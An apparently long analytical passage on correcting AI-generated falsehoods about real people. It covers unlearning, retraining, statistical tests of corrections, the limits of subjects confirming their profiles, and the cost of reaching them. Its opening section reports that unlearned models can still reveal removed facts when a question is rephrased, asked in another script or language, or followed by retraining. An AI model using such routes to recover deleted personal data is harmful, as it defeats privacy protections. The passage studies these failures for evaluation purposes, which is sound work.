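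A model trained to stop giving a fact in answer to one question may still give it in answer to another. *Confess What You Know* (2026) asked several unlearned models about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a fictional author whom the training data described as part of the LGBTQ+ community. When the training questions were chosen in either of two existing ways, the models still gave this information in slightly different words. A version of the paper's own method replaced it with the statement that the author "identifies as a female". Only the full method produced an uncertain answer. This example covers one question about one fictional author, but *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that emphasising the right words in a question could recover supposedly forgotten knowledge.

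Changing the language can have the same effect. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used fictional authors whose details human reviewers had checked in several languages. A model that had unlearned these details passed their test if its answers showed no clear statistical difference from those of a model that had never learned them. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian, and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi worked in Hindi but did not carry over consistently to other languages.

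Lizzo and Heck chose the only method that passed an English-only comparison of seven methods on three models. They conclude that tests of this kind can't certify that a model has deleted anything. They also warn that facts about fictional people, added late in training, may behave differently from facts about real people learned from the web.

Unlearning done only in English can fail even when the question is in English. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, the model was supposed to forget that Susan Ashley was born in Mexico. When asked in English where she was born, it gave that birthplace in Spanish. An automatic check for the English sentence could have counted this as a success.

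Edits aimed at single facts have similar problems. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), unlearning a simple fact carried over by about 50% to languages with similar words but only weakly to Russian and Portuguese. It also disrupted other facts, by around 8% for more distant ones. The paper mentions an earlier finding that using ROME, a well-known model-editing method, to change facts about "cheese" did not change the model's output about "fromage".

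Forgotten information can also return when somebody trains the model again. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget facts on five topics and then retrained it on two of them. On 60 questions about the other three topics, the model answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. With another method, designed to prevent this kind of relearning, the paper's measure of recovered knowledge rose to 58%. Some methods last much longer than others, but developers often retrain their models and would need to check old corrections each time.

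Even perfect unlearning would not stop a chatbot from searching the web, finding a false page about someone and repeating it.

### Retraining

The most thorough option is to remove the false material from the training text and train a new model from scratch. Only the developer can do this. Savelli and colleagues write that retraining often costs millions of dollars and takes weeks, so no developer is likely to do it for one person. In practice, people have to wait for the developer's next model and hope its training text is better.

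Retraining can remove a falsehood that the model learned from a document, but it doesn't make the model accurate. In *FAME*, the model retrained without Monica Hughes's details gave her birth date as 26 July 1984, which was also wrong. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues that a model tends to guess when a fact is missing from its training text. Deleting everything about a person therefore makes it more important that the model declines to answer questions about them.

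A new model could also learn the falsehood from copied pages or from news reports about the original error. The developer would have to repeat all the tests on the new model, since earlier results apply only to the old one.

### How to test a correction

Because a chatbot's answers vary, one answer without a false claim is weak evidence that the claim has been corrected. Suppose 2% of ChatGPT's answers about a man included a false criminal accusation, and OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem. If the man then asked about himself 20 times, he would have a 67% chance of seeing no accusation even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

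The result of a larger test depends on how many clean answers there are. If the true error rate is p and each answer is independent, the chance that n answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. If people asked about the man a million times, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false answers. The real rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test could not show that. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean answers. A single false answer among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6% and prove that the error still occurs.

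The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the questions people ask. Asking "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" 300 times tests only that question. Suppose that 2% of real questions about someone are in Hindi and all of them produce the false claim. A test only in English could find no false answers, even though the system would give 20,000 of them per million questions. Questions that don't name the person, like the one that produced the false answer about Marietje Schaake, are even harder to cover.

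A good test would use short and long questions, leading questions, several languages and different spellings of the name. If possible, the mix should match real use. The tester should start a new conversation for each question, because earlier messages can influence later answers. The answers also have to be independent. If a search engine stores a summary and shows it to 300 people, that counts as only one sample.

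The result also applies only to the system as tested. A new model, a change to the filters or a newly retrieved page could bring the error back the next day. The person described can't know about most of these changes, so the company is much better placed to repeat the test. It could run the same questions before each update, much as software companies check that old bugs haven't returned. It could also search its records of real answers for the accusation. It then wouldn't have to guess what people ask, but its staff or software would have to look through users' conversations.

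### Copies and earlier readers

Correcting the original doesn't correct its copies. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine still has the Grokipedia entry that contained the invented claims about Savage. He links to it because it proves what the entry used to say. Deleting every archived copy would destroy evidence people need for complaints and lawsuits. A better solution would be a visible note on the archived page that links to the corrected version.

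Copies in other AI systems are harder to find. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. If an AI system keeps an older copy of a Grokipedia entry, it may still repeat a claim that Grokipedia has removed. The person described would then have to complain to a second company about an error that the first had already corrected.

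Telling earlier readers is harder still. A website can put a correction at the top of a page, as Ars Technica did with its editor's note, but only readers who return will see it. A chatbot company often stores its users' conversations, so it may be able to find the users who received a false accusation and send each of them a correction, or add one to the old conversation. But it would have to search private conversations for a name, and the correction might remind people of an accusation they had forgotten or never believed.

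European law already contains a similar duty. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to inform each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person the data describe asks who the recipients are, the company must tell them. Chatbot users could count as recipients, because the GDPR's definition includes individuals, but naming them would reveal what they had asked in private. A company could avoid this by contacting the users itself.

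Without such a message, the person described has to know who read the false statement. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac could at least explain Google's error to the First Nation that cancelled his concert, because it had confronted him with the summary. A job applicant who isn't told why they were rejected would not know there was anything to explain.

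## What does it prove when the named person confirms a description?

How much a person's confirmation of a description proves depends on what she can know and what she wants readers to believe. Suppose a website sends an economist an AI-written draft of her profile, which says that she supports a carbon tax, joined her university in 2014, showed in her best-known paper that fuel taxes reduce driving, and persuaded the government to raise them. If she confirms all four claims, her answer is much better evidence for the first than for the last.

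### Current views and intentions

The economist is the best source on whether she supports the tax today. Wikipedia follows a similar principle in its policy on biographies of living persons. Editors may put someone in a category for a religious belief or sexual orientation only if the person has publicly identified that way and the belief or orientation is relevant to their public life.

People can also spot misreadings that an outsider would miss. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 conclusions that an AI system had drawn about them from their chat histories. The participants rated 77% of the conclusions accurate. One participant said the system had inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course. Another objected that it had treated a single request as a habit. Both conclusions had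 some basis in the chats, but only the participant knew why the text was there.

The participants also distinguished false conclusions from unwelcome ones, rating 15 of the 215 conclusions accurate but uncomfortable. They had little reason to deny these because they were answering researchers in private. People have more reason to call an unwelcome truth false when it appears in a public profile.

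Confirmation doesn't show that the person is sincere. A minister may confirm that she supports a policy she privately opposes, so "says she supports" is safer wording than "supports". People are also less reliable about their past intentions, because someone who explains why they took a job fifteen years ago may give reasons that occurred to them later.

People are probably more likely to confirm a flattering error about themselves than an insulting one. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, had 238 people play an investment game and then gave them made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones. Lee estimates that people rated the validity of the favourable AI predictions at 5.2 out of 7 and the unfavourable ones at 3.8.

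However, the participants had no way to check a prediction. Tina Winterlik rejected Google's flattering claim that she was a "prominent citizen advocate" because she knew what she had and hadn't done. People are probably most likely to accept flattery when it is vague, such as "widely respected", because they can't compare it with their memories.

### Dates, jobs and posts

People are good at catching an outdated employer or a namesake's criminal record in a description of themselves. Jeffery Battle could have rejected the terrorism conviction that Bing attributed to him in seconds. People are more likely to miss a year they misremember or to accept a slightly inflated title, as when a lecturer lets "professor" stand. Somebody else usually has a record of these facts, so a publisher can check those records too.

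ORCID, an organisation that gives researchers permanent identifiers and public records of their work, distinguishes what researchers add to their own records from what other organisations add. Researchers control their records, and any job or publication they add carries a label showing that they added it (ORCID, 2022). With the researcher's permission, a university can add a job, a publisher an article or a funder a grant. ORCID calls these validated items "trust markers".

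The same dataset can appear in ORCID with or without a green check mark. According to DataCite's *Why don’t my works have a trust marker in ORCID*, an item gets the mark if DataCite, which registers identifiers for research data, adds the item automatically, but not if the researcher adds it by hand. The mark therefore shows who vouches for the entry, and an entry without the mark may be just as accurate.

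Google gives less weight to the person's own word. Its *About knowledge panels* calls the people in knowledge panels, the boxes of facts that appear with search results, "self-authoritative". Google can make some corrections directly, such as changes to social media links, for people who have proved their identity, but it generally compares their suggestions with other public information. This makes it harder for people to add a prize they never won, but also harder to correct an error about someone the press has never covered.

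### The meaning of published work

Authors know what they measured, so Madison Williams-Hoffman could see at once that the AI summary of her study was wrong to report three measurements instead of 51. Authors are less reliable at catching exaggeration, because a scientist may be happy with "the drug relieves pain" as a summary of a six-week trial in 60 adults.

People can also read their later views into their earlier work. If an economist now believes that fuel taxes work mainly by getting people to buy smaller cars, she may confirm a summary that attributes this idea to an earlier paper of hers that never mentions it. The publisher should compare the summary with the paper and ask her separately what she thinks now.

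A 2012 dispute between the novelist Philip Roth and Wikipedia shows the limits of an author's word as evidence. Wikipedia's article on *The Human Stain* linked the novel to the life of the critic Anatole Broyard. Roth said he had based it on something that happened to his friend Melvin Tumin, a sociologist, but a Wikipedia administrator told him the site required secondary sources. Roth then published an open letter in The New Yorker, which editors could cite. He was the best witness to what had inspired him, but his account didn't change the fact that reviewers had seen Broyard in the book, and a good article can report both.

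### Conduct, influence and disputes

An economist who confirms that she influenced a tax law may remember a meeting with a minister that nobody else recorded, but she would also like the description to be true. The official who drafted the tax would probably be a better witness to her influence. Her confirmation is stronger evidence when the description is damaging, since people rarely admit to misconduct they didn't commit. If she denies a damaging description, her word is much weaker evidence.

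Asking the named person would still catch invented events, like those in Charlie Savage's Grokipedia entry, and mistaken roles, as when Copilot described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as a criminal. But it also gives people a chance to remove true criticism.

Wikipedia lets editors use what people publish about themselves only under certain conditions, including that it is not unduly self-serving and makes no claims about third parties. If several reliable sources document a relevant allegation against a public figure, the article should include it even if the person objects, along with any denial. The economist could therefore deny an accusation on her own website and have Wikipedia report the denial, but editors couldn't cite the same page for claims about her accuser.

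Wikipedia discourages people from writing about themselves, but it asks editors to be lenient with those who try to fix errors in articles about them. The subjects may correct obvious mistakes and remove unsourced claims. If they object to anything else, other editors check the claim and decide from the evidence whether to keep it. A publisher of AI-written profiles could adopt the same rule, though in a dispute it would also need to ask the other side.

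### What people change when researchers ask them

Qualitative researchers often ask the people they have studied to review a transcript or a set of findings, a practice called member checking. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, sent transcripts to 51 people they had interviewed about Canadian health policy. Sixteen returned changes:

| Change | Number |
| --- | --- |
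| Improved grammar or clarified wording | 204 |
| Added a new statement | 43 |
| Removed a statement | 39 |
| Corrected a transcription error | 39 |
| Supplied a missing detail | 11 |
| Corrected a detail they had given in the interview | 6 |

Only 56 of the interviewees' 342 changes corrected or supplied a fact. Interviewees removed statements as often as they corrected transcription errors, and two removed particularly important or controversial statements. The study's ethics rules required the researchers to respect these deletions. If a publisher gave people the same right to delete statements from their profiles, the profiles would probably lose some true criticism.

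Hagens and colleagues had already corrected most transcription errors by listening to the recordings. They suggest asking interviewees specific questions instead of sending everyone a full transcript. But the interviewees themselves had got six details wrong, and nobody could have found those errors by listening to the recordings.

Reviewing a researcher's interpretation is more like reviewing an AI-written profile, and the results vary. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve participants commented on a 15-page report of the findings, and the researchers did not have to change any interpretation. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous perspectives in British Columbia, feedback from six participants led the researchers to revise some concepts and merge others.

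Participants who agree with a researcher's findings may think the findings are right, or they may be deferring to the researcher. For *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026) took preliminary findings about pressures on local people back to 88 people in and around a Vietnamese national park. Participants ranked the pressures differently from the earlier analysis. The researchers think people had probably spoken less freely in the earlier interviews, partly because authorities were present. They conclude that member checking is most valuable for dialogue and shared understanding, not for "confirming truth". An economist whose own university sends her a profile of herself might similarly approve it because objecting would be awkward.

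A record is better evidence of what someone said than anyone's memory. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), four of the five interviewees discussed the preliminary findings and disputed or qualified some of them. The researcher later used Anthropic's Claude to compare the quotations with the transcripts and found several credited to the wrong participant in the draft. The interviewees may never have seen those quotations, but the comparison would have been worthwhile even if they had approved them.

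### Checking facts without giving approval

Many journalists check facts with the people they write about but refuse to let them approve the text. Magazine fact-checkers may phone someone to go through the claims about them without showing them the article. In 2012 The New York Times told its reporters to refuse when sources demanded to approve their quotations as a condition of an interview. Hagens and colleagues found that people who receive a full text mostly rework the wording and some take out what they regret having said, which may explain why journalists refuse.

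Asking the person to confirm each fact separately has a disadvantage too, because it hides what the description omits and emphasises. A doctor could confirm that prosecutors charged her with fraud in 2015 without learning that her profile leaves out her acquittal. In *Experiences of cancer care during COVID-19*, one patient asked the researchers to emphasise her fears about the virus, a request that a list of facts would not have prompted.

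A reporter investigating a minister has good reasons to keep the draft secret, but the publisher of a routine profile usually doesn't. The publisher could show the person the whole text, ask about each claim, and promise to consider corrections without promising to accept them.

### What a useful confirmation records

The publisher first has to know who is answering. Google lets people claim a knowledge panel by signing in to an official account, for example on YouTube or Facebook, and then authorise representatives. Signing in shows that someone controls the account, but that person may be a publicist. A publicist can confirm a client's birth date but is a weaker source on what the client believes.

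Researchers can show a verified university email domain on their ORCID record. PhysioNet's *Trust Markers with ORCID* (2022) describes using the validated items in these records to help verify people who want access to medical datasets. Private individuals with no official account or institution would need another method.

An objection should require less proof of identity than a confirmation. A court record showing that a conviction never happened is equally good evidence whoever sends it, but a "confirmed" label is worthless if an impostor did the confirming. Whitebridge, which sells reports on named people, allegedly demanded a certified electronic signature before it would correct anything, which puts a strict identity check on objections, where it is less needed.

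The named person also needs to answer each claim separately. Some of Hagens's interviewees admitted they had not read their transcripts carefully because the transcripts were too long, and a single "approve" button would hide this. The economist should be able to answer that a claim is true, false, true but unwelcome, or something she can't judge. Emily Bell, the journalism professor, would need another option for a quotation she agrees with but never said.

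A confirmation covers only the wording that the person saw. Grokipedia rewrote its articles on a large scale in March 2026, so any earlier confirmation would have been little evidence about the new text. A publisher should store the confirmed text with the date and the confirmer's name, much as ORCID records who made each assertion and when. If a sentence changes, the publisher should stop marking it as confirmed until the person confirms the new wording.

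Some confirmations should expire even if the text stays the same. A birth date doesn't change, but the economist may stop supporting a carbon tax. Readers need to see when she last confirmed her view, and the publisher should eventually ask again or remove the mark. If a chatbot describes her, she could confirm the facts it uses but not the answers it will give.

### Why silence is not confirmation

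Someone who doesn't reply may have missed the email, taken it for spam or refused to help a company that never asked permission to write about them. *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression* shows how misleading it can be to count silence as agreement. Researchers offered 31 focus group participants the chance to check the transcript of their group's discussion. Seven did, and four of them asked for minor changes. Counting everyone who didn't check as satisfied would have suggested that 27 of the 31 participants (87%) wanted no changes, when only three of the seven who checked (43%) asked for none.

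Even a person who sends a text back has not necessarily confirmed it. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), 66 people talked to an AI interviewer and then submitted its summary of the conversation. Two summaries covered a different topic from the one in the participant's questionnaire record. The researchers don't treat the submissions as evidence that the summaries were faithful, because they had not collected the full conversations to check the summaries against.

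Silence does not count as consent under European data protection law, and it is even weaker as evidence that a description is true. When someone asks for access to a Google knowledge panel that another person already manages, Google emails the current managers, and the panel becomes claimable again if they don't answer within three business days. That may be a reasonable way to deal with abandoned accounts, but if the same deadline applied to facts, a false profile could be marked "confirmed" while its subject was on holiday. Publishers should avoid labels such as "declined to confirm", which could make a refusal look like an admission.

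### Who takes on the risk and the work

According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a person's consent to the publication of a defamatory statement is generally a complete defence. Confirming a description is not the same as consenting to its publication, but if the economist confirmed her profile knowing that it was about to appear, the publisher could argue that she had also consented. Her confirmation would also help the publisher show that it had taken reasonable care. Neither argument should apply to sentences added after she read the draft.

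Asking the named person to confirm a description can also increase the publisher's risk. If she replies that a claim is false, the publisher has notice before publication and will be in a worse position if it prints the claim anyway. A cautious publisher might therefore not ask, or it might use terms that make people responsible for errors they overlook. Such terms would be unfair to someone who neither wrote the profile nor chose the system that did. In a fair request, the publisher would state that it remains responsible, that a confirmation doesn't waive later corrections, and that ignoring the request has no legal effect.

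Asking people to confirm a description also gives them unpaid work. Hagens and colleagues note that reviewing a transcript takes considerable time and effort, and that several interviewees were uncomfortable seeing their own grammar. Those interviewees had agreed to take part in a study, whereas the economist never asked for a profile. The publisher should therefore check every claim against its source and fix what it can before contacting her, then point out the claims it could not settle.

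### The value of being asked

People may want to be asked even when their answer proves little. Some participants in Vietnam told Rakowski and colleagues that no researchers had ever come back to them with results before, and many appreciated that this team did. Seven of Hagens's interviewees withdrew statements, which would have been hard to do without seeing the transcripts. If Grammarly had asked Julia Angwin before giving advice under her name, she could have refused.

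Asking people to confirm a description is respectful only if their answer can change what is published. Rakowski and colleagues warn that researchers must be prepared to revise their interpretations, or the exercise is merely "performative". A company that has already decided to publish and only wants a "confirmed" label offers people much less than a researcher who is willing to revise.

A publisher can take a refusal seriously without giving everyone a veto. Wikipedia's policy, for example, allows an article about a relatively unknown person to be deleted if that person requests it and the editors reach no rough consensus.

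## Can confirmation work for thousands or millions of people?

Confirmation can repair a false profile only if the publisher reaches the person described, the person answers, and they notice the error. For a large set of profiles:

share of flawed profiles repaired = share of people reached × share of those who answer × share of errors they catch

Suppose a company reaches 60% of the people it describes, 35% of those people answer, and they catch 80% of the errors. Confirmation would then correct about 17% of the flawed profiles. In the earlier example of 10,000 profiles with 25 claims each, about 4,000 contained a false statement. The company would correct about 670 of them and leave about 3,300 uncorrected.

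Raising any one of these shares to 100% would still leave more than half of the flawed profiles unrepaired. The company would repair 21% of them if people caught every error, 28% if it reached everyone, and 48% if everyone it reached answered.

The formula also assumes that people with flawed profiles are as easy to reach as anyone else, which is probably too optimistic. When half the people in the example were well known, errors affected 12% of their profiles and 59% of the others'. If the company could reach 80% of the well-known people but only 40% of the others, it would still reach 60% of everyone, but it would repair only 13% of the flawed profiles. But people are probably more likely to answer when a draft accuses them of a crime than when it gets a date wrong, so confirmation may work better for serious errors.

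### How many people a publisher can reach

The best evidence on reaching people comes from researchers who email authors about their published papers. *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* (2013) reports that researchers found an apparently working author email address, either in the paper or online, for 74% of the plant and animal studies they checked. The odds of finding one fell by 7% for each year since publication. If 90% of new papers had a working address, about 68% would still have one after twenty years at that rate.

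Addresses can stop working quickly. *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* (2024) followed up 84 publications from 2020 that offered data on request, and about 8% of the authors' addresses no longer worked. Cooper, Talens Bou and Varley-Campbell (2019) report in *Evaluating the effectiveness, efficiency, cost and value of contacting study authors* that 23 of 83 emails bounced in a British study. They found new addresses for 16 of the 23 authors by searching online.

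Authors are unusually easy to reach because journals print their addresses so that strangers can write to them. Most private individuals have no such address. If a company guesses an address, it may send a stranger with the same name a draft that mentions a criminal conviction.

### How many people answer

Between 2017 and 2023, a German research group sent brain-imaging researchers 377 requests for unpublished results or clarifications. Of these requests, 52% received a reply and only 29% produced useful information, according to Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026) in *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*. Some researchers promised to send data and never did, and busy people might likewise promise to look at a profile later and never do it.

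Rating one's own papers is closer to confirming a description. Skeptical Science's *The Consensus Project self-rating data now available* reports that a team emailed over 8,500 climate scientists, asking them to rate how far their papers endorsed the consensus on global warming. About 1,200 (14%) did.

The lowest rate comes from a university that wanted to document the careers of researchers it had supported. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 11.9% responded to the university's requests for information, and that responses declined over time. The paper also cites higher response rates at two centres elsewhere. At one, 12 of 20 invited researchers responded, and at the other, 67% completed a survey.

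Some of these rates already count a dead address as a non-response, so multiplying them by the share of people reached would count the same failures twice. The table below therefore treats each rate as covering both reaching people and getting an answer. It applies each rate to the 4,000 flawed profiles and keeps the assumption that people catch 80% of the errors.

| Source of the rate | Reached and answered | Flawed profiles left |
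| --- | --- | --- |
| Arvan and colleagues, the university's own requests | 12% | 3,620 |
| Skeptical Science | 14% | 3,550 |
| *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* | 37% | 2,820 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 43% | 2,620 |
| Müller and colleagues | 52% | 2,340 |

The invented values of 60% and 35% give a combined rate of 21%, which is within this range. Even the survey's 67% response rate would leave about 1,860 flawed profiles.

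These rates are an imperfect guide to confirmation. Reading a short profile is easier than finding old data, so people should be more likely to respond. But the researchers were writing to colleagues about their work, whereas an email from an unknown company asking someone to check their personal details looks like a scam. The 80% is a guess. A company could measure the real figure by asking volunteers to check drafts of their own profiles that contain a few deliberate errors, and telling them about the errors afterwards.

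### Who does not answer, and whether reminders help

Müller's group was much more likely to get a reply from authors whom someone on the team knew personally, and less likely to get one when it wrote to the address printed in the paper. Müller and colleagues point out that the contact author is often a junior researcher, who may soon move to another institution or leave academia. Others retire or die. The group could not tell whether a silent author had ignored the email, lost it among junk mail or never received it.

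One reminder is usually worth sending. Cooper and colleagues had 22 answers before they sent reminders and 38 afterwards. In Müller's study, reminders raised the response rate from 44% to 52%, although the group did not send them consistently. The group also sent 24 second reminders, and only one brought a first reply. People who have ignored two emails will probably ignore a third, and a company that keeps writing imposes on people who never asked for a profile.

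People who reply may also be unable to confirm the facts. *National Institutes of Health Toolbox Cognition Battery in Clinical Populations* reviewed studies that used a set of cognitive tests. The researchers emailed 116 authors for missing information, and 16 of the 47 who replied could not provide any. A publisher would similarly hear from people who no longer remember details such as the year they changed jobs.

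### The time spent asking and answering

Cooper's team timed its work with a stopwatch. Contacting the authors took a graduate trainee just under seven hours, or about 11 minutes per reply, not counting the time spent evaluating replies. Much of the seven hours went on finding addresses and adapting a standard email to each author. Contacting them cost £80.33, or £2.11 per reply.

The team spent just under five minutes on each person they tried to contact, including those who never answered. At that rate, contacting the people in 10,000 profiles would take about 785 hours and cost around £9,000 at the trainee's 2017 wage. If this repaired 670 profiles, each repair would cost about £14, plus the cost of checking people's corrections. A company could reduce the cost by automating the emails. Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than people not replying, at least for a company that earns more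 than a pound or so from each profile.

A company that rewrote its profiles every three months would need new confirmations each time, or 40,000 requests a year. If each person reached had an independent 35% chance of answering each round, 82% would answer at least once in four rounds. The actual share would probably be lower, because the results of the reminders suggest that the same people tend to stay silent. The company should ask only about sentences that have changed, which would save time for both sides.

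The work also falls on the people described. Suppose a professor has written 100 papers and four services publish an AI summary of each. Checking every summary for five minutes would take her 33 hours, and the services might ask again whenever they adopted a new model. Müller and colleagues note that researchers already receive a flood of reminders from journals, conferences and funders. If confirmation became common, response rates would probably fall below those in the table, which come from a time when few publishers asked.

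A shared record would reduce this work. A researcher could confirm her jobs and degrees once, for example in her ORCID record, and every publisher could use them. ORCID records also help publishers find people, since researchers keep the same record when they change employers. But the researcher would be confirming only the underlying facts, and each publisher's system could still describe them wrongly.

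### AI summaries in the ACM Digital Library

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, runs a large online library of research papers. In December 2025 it added AI-written summaries to the papers' web pages. The summaries appeared by default, and readers had to select a tab to see the authors' abstracts.

Authors objected within days. Someone posting as wilbowma checked several summaries, wrote that all of them contained subtle errors that could easily mislead even experts, and urged other authors to check their own. Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, also drew wide attention to the change.

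The library soon went back to showing the authors' abstracts by default. It kept the summaries but labelled them as AI-generated, with the date of generation, according to *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (Nelson, 2026). Michael Nelson sits on the library's board, which he says did not know about the change beforehand. He calls showing the summaries first "a terrible idea" but suspects it was an oversight.

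ACM restored the default for every paper with a single change, but it had to correct the summaries one at a time. Authors could report an error through a feedback button or by emailing the library's staff, and ACM said that it regularly audited the summaries for hallucinations. SciSummary, the company that writes them, was processing more than 300,000 papers (Heckel, 2026, *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*). If one summary in a hundred contained an error, staff would have about 3,000 to correct, and they would learn of most of them only if an author happened to look.

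ACM could instead ask authors first. It could publish a summary only if the author opted in, or publish it unless the author opted out. Nelson sees a good case for either but argues that neither deals with the many authors ACM can't reach, since its oldest journal began in 1954. Papers by authors who have died would never get a summary under an opt-in rule, and under an opt-out rule they would get one that their authors could not object to.

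He proposes letting people edit the summaries directly, as on a wiki, possibly limiting edits to logged-in authors. Authors would then not have to wait for staff to make corrections. Elsevier took weeks to correct its AI-written text about Madison Williams-Hoffman's study. Elsevier had invited readers to rate the quality of its answers, according to Times Higher Education, but a low rating would not have told staff what was wrong.

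If only authors could edit the summaries, nobody would be left to correct those of the papers from 1954. Former students, co-authors and other specialists could correct them if ACM gave them access. They could also introduce errors or promote their own views, so the library would need a public history of edits and someone to settle disputes. Open editing also depends on someone noticing the errors. Nelson observes that people judge AI summaries much more harshly in their own field than in others, so the readers who rely most on a summary are the least likely to correct it.

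Nelson also suggests writing several summaries of each paper for different audiences, from schoolchildren to researchers. That could make the papers more useful, but three summaries per paper would give authors more than 900,000 to check.

### Bisnode and six million people

Informing people is easier than getting their confirmation because they don't have to reply. Bisnode, a company that sold business reports, still found informing everyone too expensive. It had taken the details of millions of Polish sole traders and company officers from public registers, and European data protection law required it to tell them. In April 2018 it emailed the people whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for everyone else.

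Poland's data protection authority, UODO, fined Bisnode in March 2019. The figures below come from UODO's *Decision ZSPR.421.3.2018* (2019).

| | People |
| --- | --- |
| Informed by email | 682,439 |
| Not informed, only a mobile number on file | 181,142 |
| Not informed, only a postal address on file | 6,490,226 |
| Objected by September 2018 | 12,630 |

Bisnode had informed about 9% of these people, and just under 2% of those it informed had objected. The authority's press release, reproduced in the EDPB's *First fine imposed by the President of the Personal Data Protection Office* (2019), states that more than 12,000 of about 90,000 people objected, which would be over 13%. The decision is the more reliable source. The 90,000 may be a slip for 900,000, since Bisnode sent 902,837 emails.

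The 2% suggests that few people act when a company they have never dealt with writes to them. It does not measure how accurate Bisnode's records were, because objecting to the use of one's data is different from reporting an error.

Bisnode estimated that registered letters would cost over 33.7 million zlotys (about €7.7 million, according to Mondaq), or 5.20 zlotys for each person with only a postal address on file. The company's 2018 revenue was 34.8 million zlotys, or about 4.60 zlotys per record in its database, which is less than the cost of one registered letter.

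UODO answered that the law did not require registered post and that Bisnode could have used ordinary letters or the telephone. It said a notice on Bisnode's website was not enough when the company had people's contact details. UODO fined Bisnode 943,470 zlotys (about €220,000) and ordered it to inform the remaining sole traders within three months. The order did not cover company directors and shareholders, because the registers did not list their addresses and looking for them might have taken disproportionate effort. According to Polish press reports, Bisnode planned to delete the affected records instead of writing to people.

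Bisnode appealed. UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023) reports that a Warsaw court upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business or had suspended their business. The court annulled the order about former traders, whose current addresses Bisnode said it did not have. It also annulled the fine, because the number of people affected had influenced the amount. In September 2023 Poland's highest administrative court rejected Bisnode's further appeal. It held that courts should interpret the exception for disproportionate effort narrowly and generally reserve it for public purposes such as research and archives. UODO then had to reconsider the fine and the order about former traders.

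At least in Poland, a company that profits from profiles will therefore struggle to argue that it has too many people to inform if it already has their contact details. The Warsaw court also told UODO to consider whether Bisnode was keeping the former traders' data accurate and up to date, as the law requires. The same question applies to AI-written profiles, because if a company can't reach someone because every address it has is out of date, the rest of the profile may be too.

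### What to publish about people who do not answer

With the invented values, 2,100 of the 10,000 people answer and 7,900 don't. If errors are spread evenly, 840 of those who answer have flawed profiles. They get 672 repaired and overlook the errors in the other 168. Another 3,160 flawed profiles belong to people who don't answer, so the result depends mostly on what the company does when it gets no reply.

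| If the person does not answer | Profiles published | Profiles with an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish nothing | 2,100 | 168 |
| Publish with a label | 10,000 | 3,328 |
| Publish only claims that pass a source check | 10,000 | about 1,100 |
| Publish unless the person objects | 10,000 | 3,328 |

Publishing nothing prevents the most errors, but it also removes 4,740 accurate profiles. Readers lose them, and so do people who would have liked a profile but missed the email. The rule also lets anyone suppress a description by ignoring the request, which may be acceptable for a private individual but would be a poor one for a government minister.

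A label such as "not checked by the person described" doesn't correct errors, but it helps readers judge how reliable a profile is. About 40% of the labelled profiles would contain an error, compared with 8% of the confirmed ones. The 4,740 people whose unconfirmed profiles are accurate lose some credibility because of errors in other people's profiles. The 168 people who overlooked an error may be worse off, since their inaccurate profiles are now marked as confirmed.

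The company could instead publish only claims that a cited source supports, including direct quotations. The figure of about 1,100 is based on the assumption that this source check removes three-quarters of the false claims, which lowers the error rate from 2% to 0.5% per claim. The check would also remove true claims, because AI systems often fail to cite a page that supports what they write. People who have had little published about them would lose the most. Their profiles may shrink to a line or two, which may be about a lawsuit if their only mention in a newspaper was in connection with one.

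Publishing unless the person objects is the easiest rule for the company. Researchers sometimes use this rule when they assess other people's work. In *Weaknesses in the reporting of cross-sectional studies according to the STROBE statement*, a team checked articles about the health of Peruvian adults against a list of reporting standards and emailed the results to each article's contact author. The team sent a reminder after seven days and treated its assessment as final if the author had not replied within 14 days.

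That was reasonable because three researchers had read each article and anyone could repeat the check. An AI-written profile that nobody has checked deserves less trust. Under this rule, all the harm from the errors falls on the 3,160 people who have flawed profiles and did not reply, and readers get no warning, as they would from a label. People who never received the email are worst off because they had no chance to object.

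### Keeping confirmation for the claims that need it

A company could make better use of people's limited attention by asking them to check only sensitive claims, where an error does the most harm, and statements about their own views, on which they are usually the best source. Other people can check the rest.

| Kind of claim | Before publication | If the person does not answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
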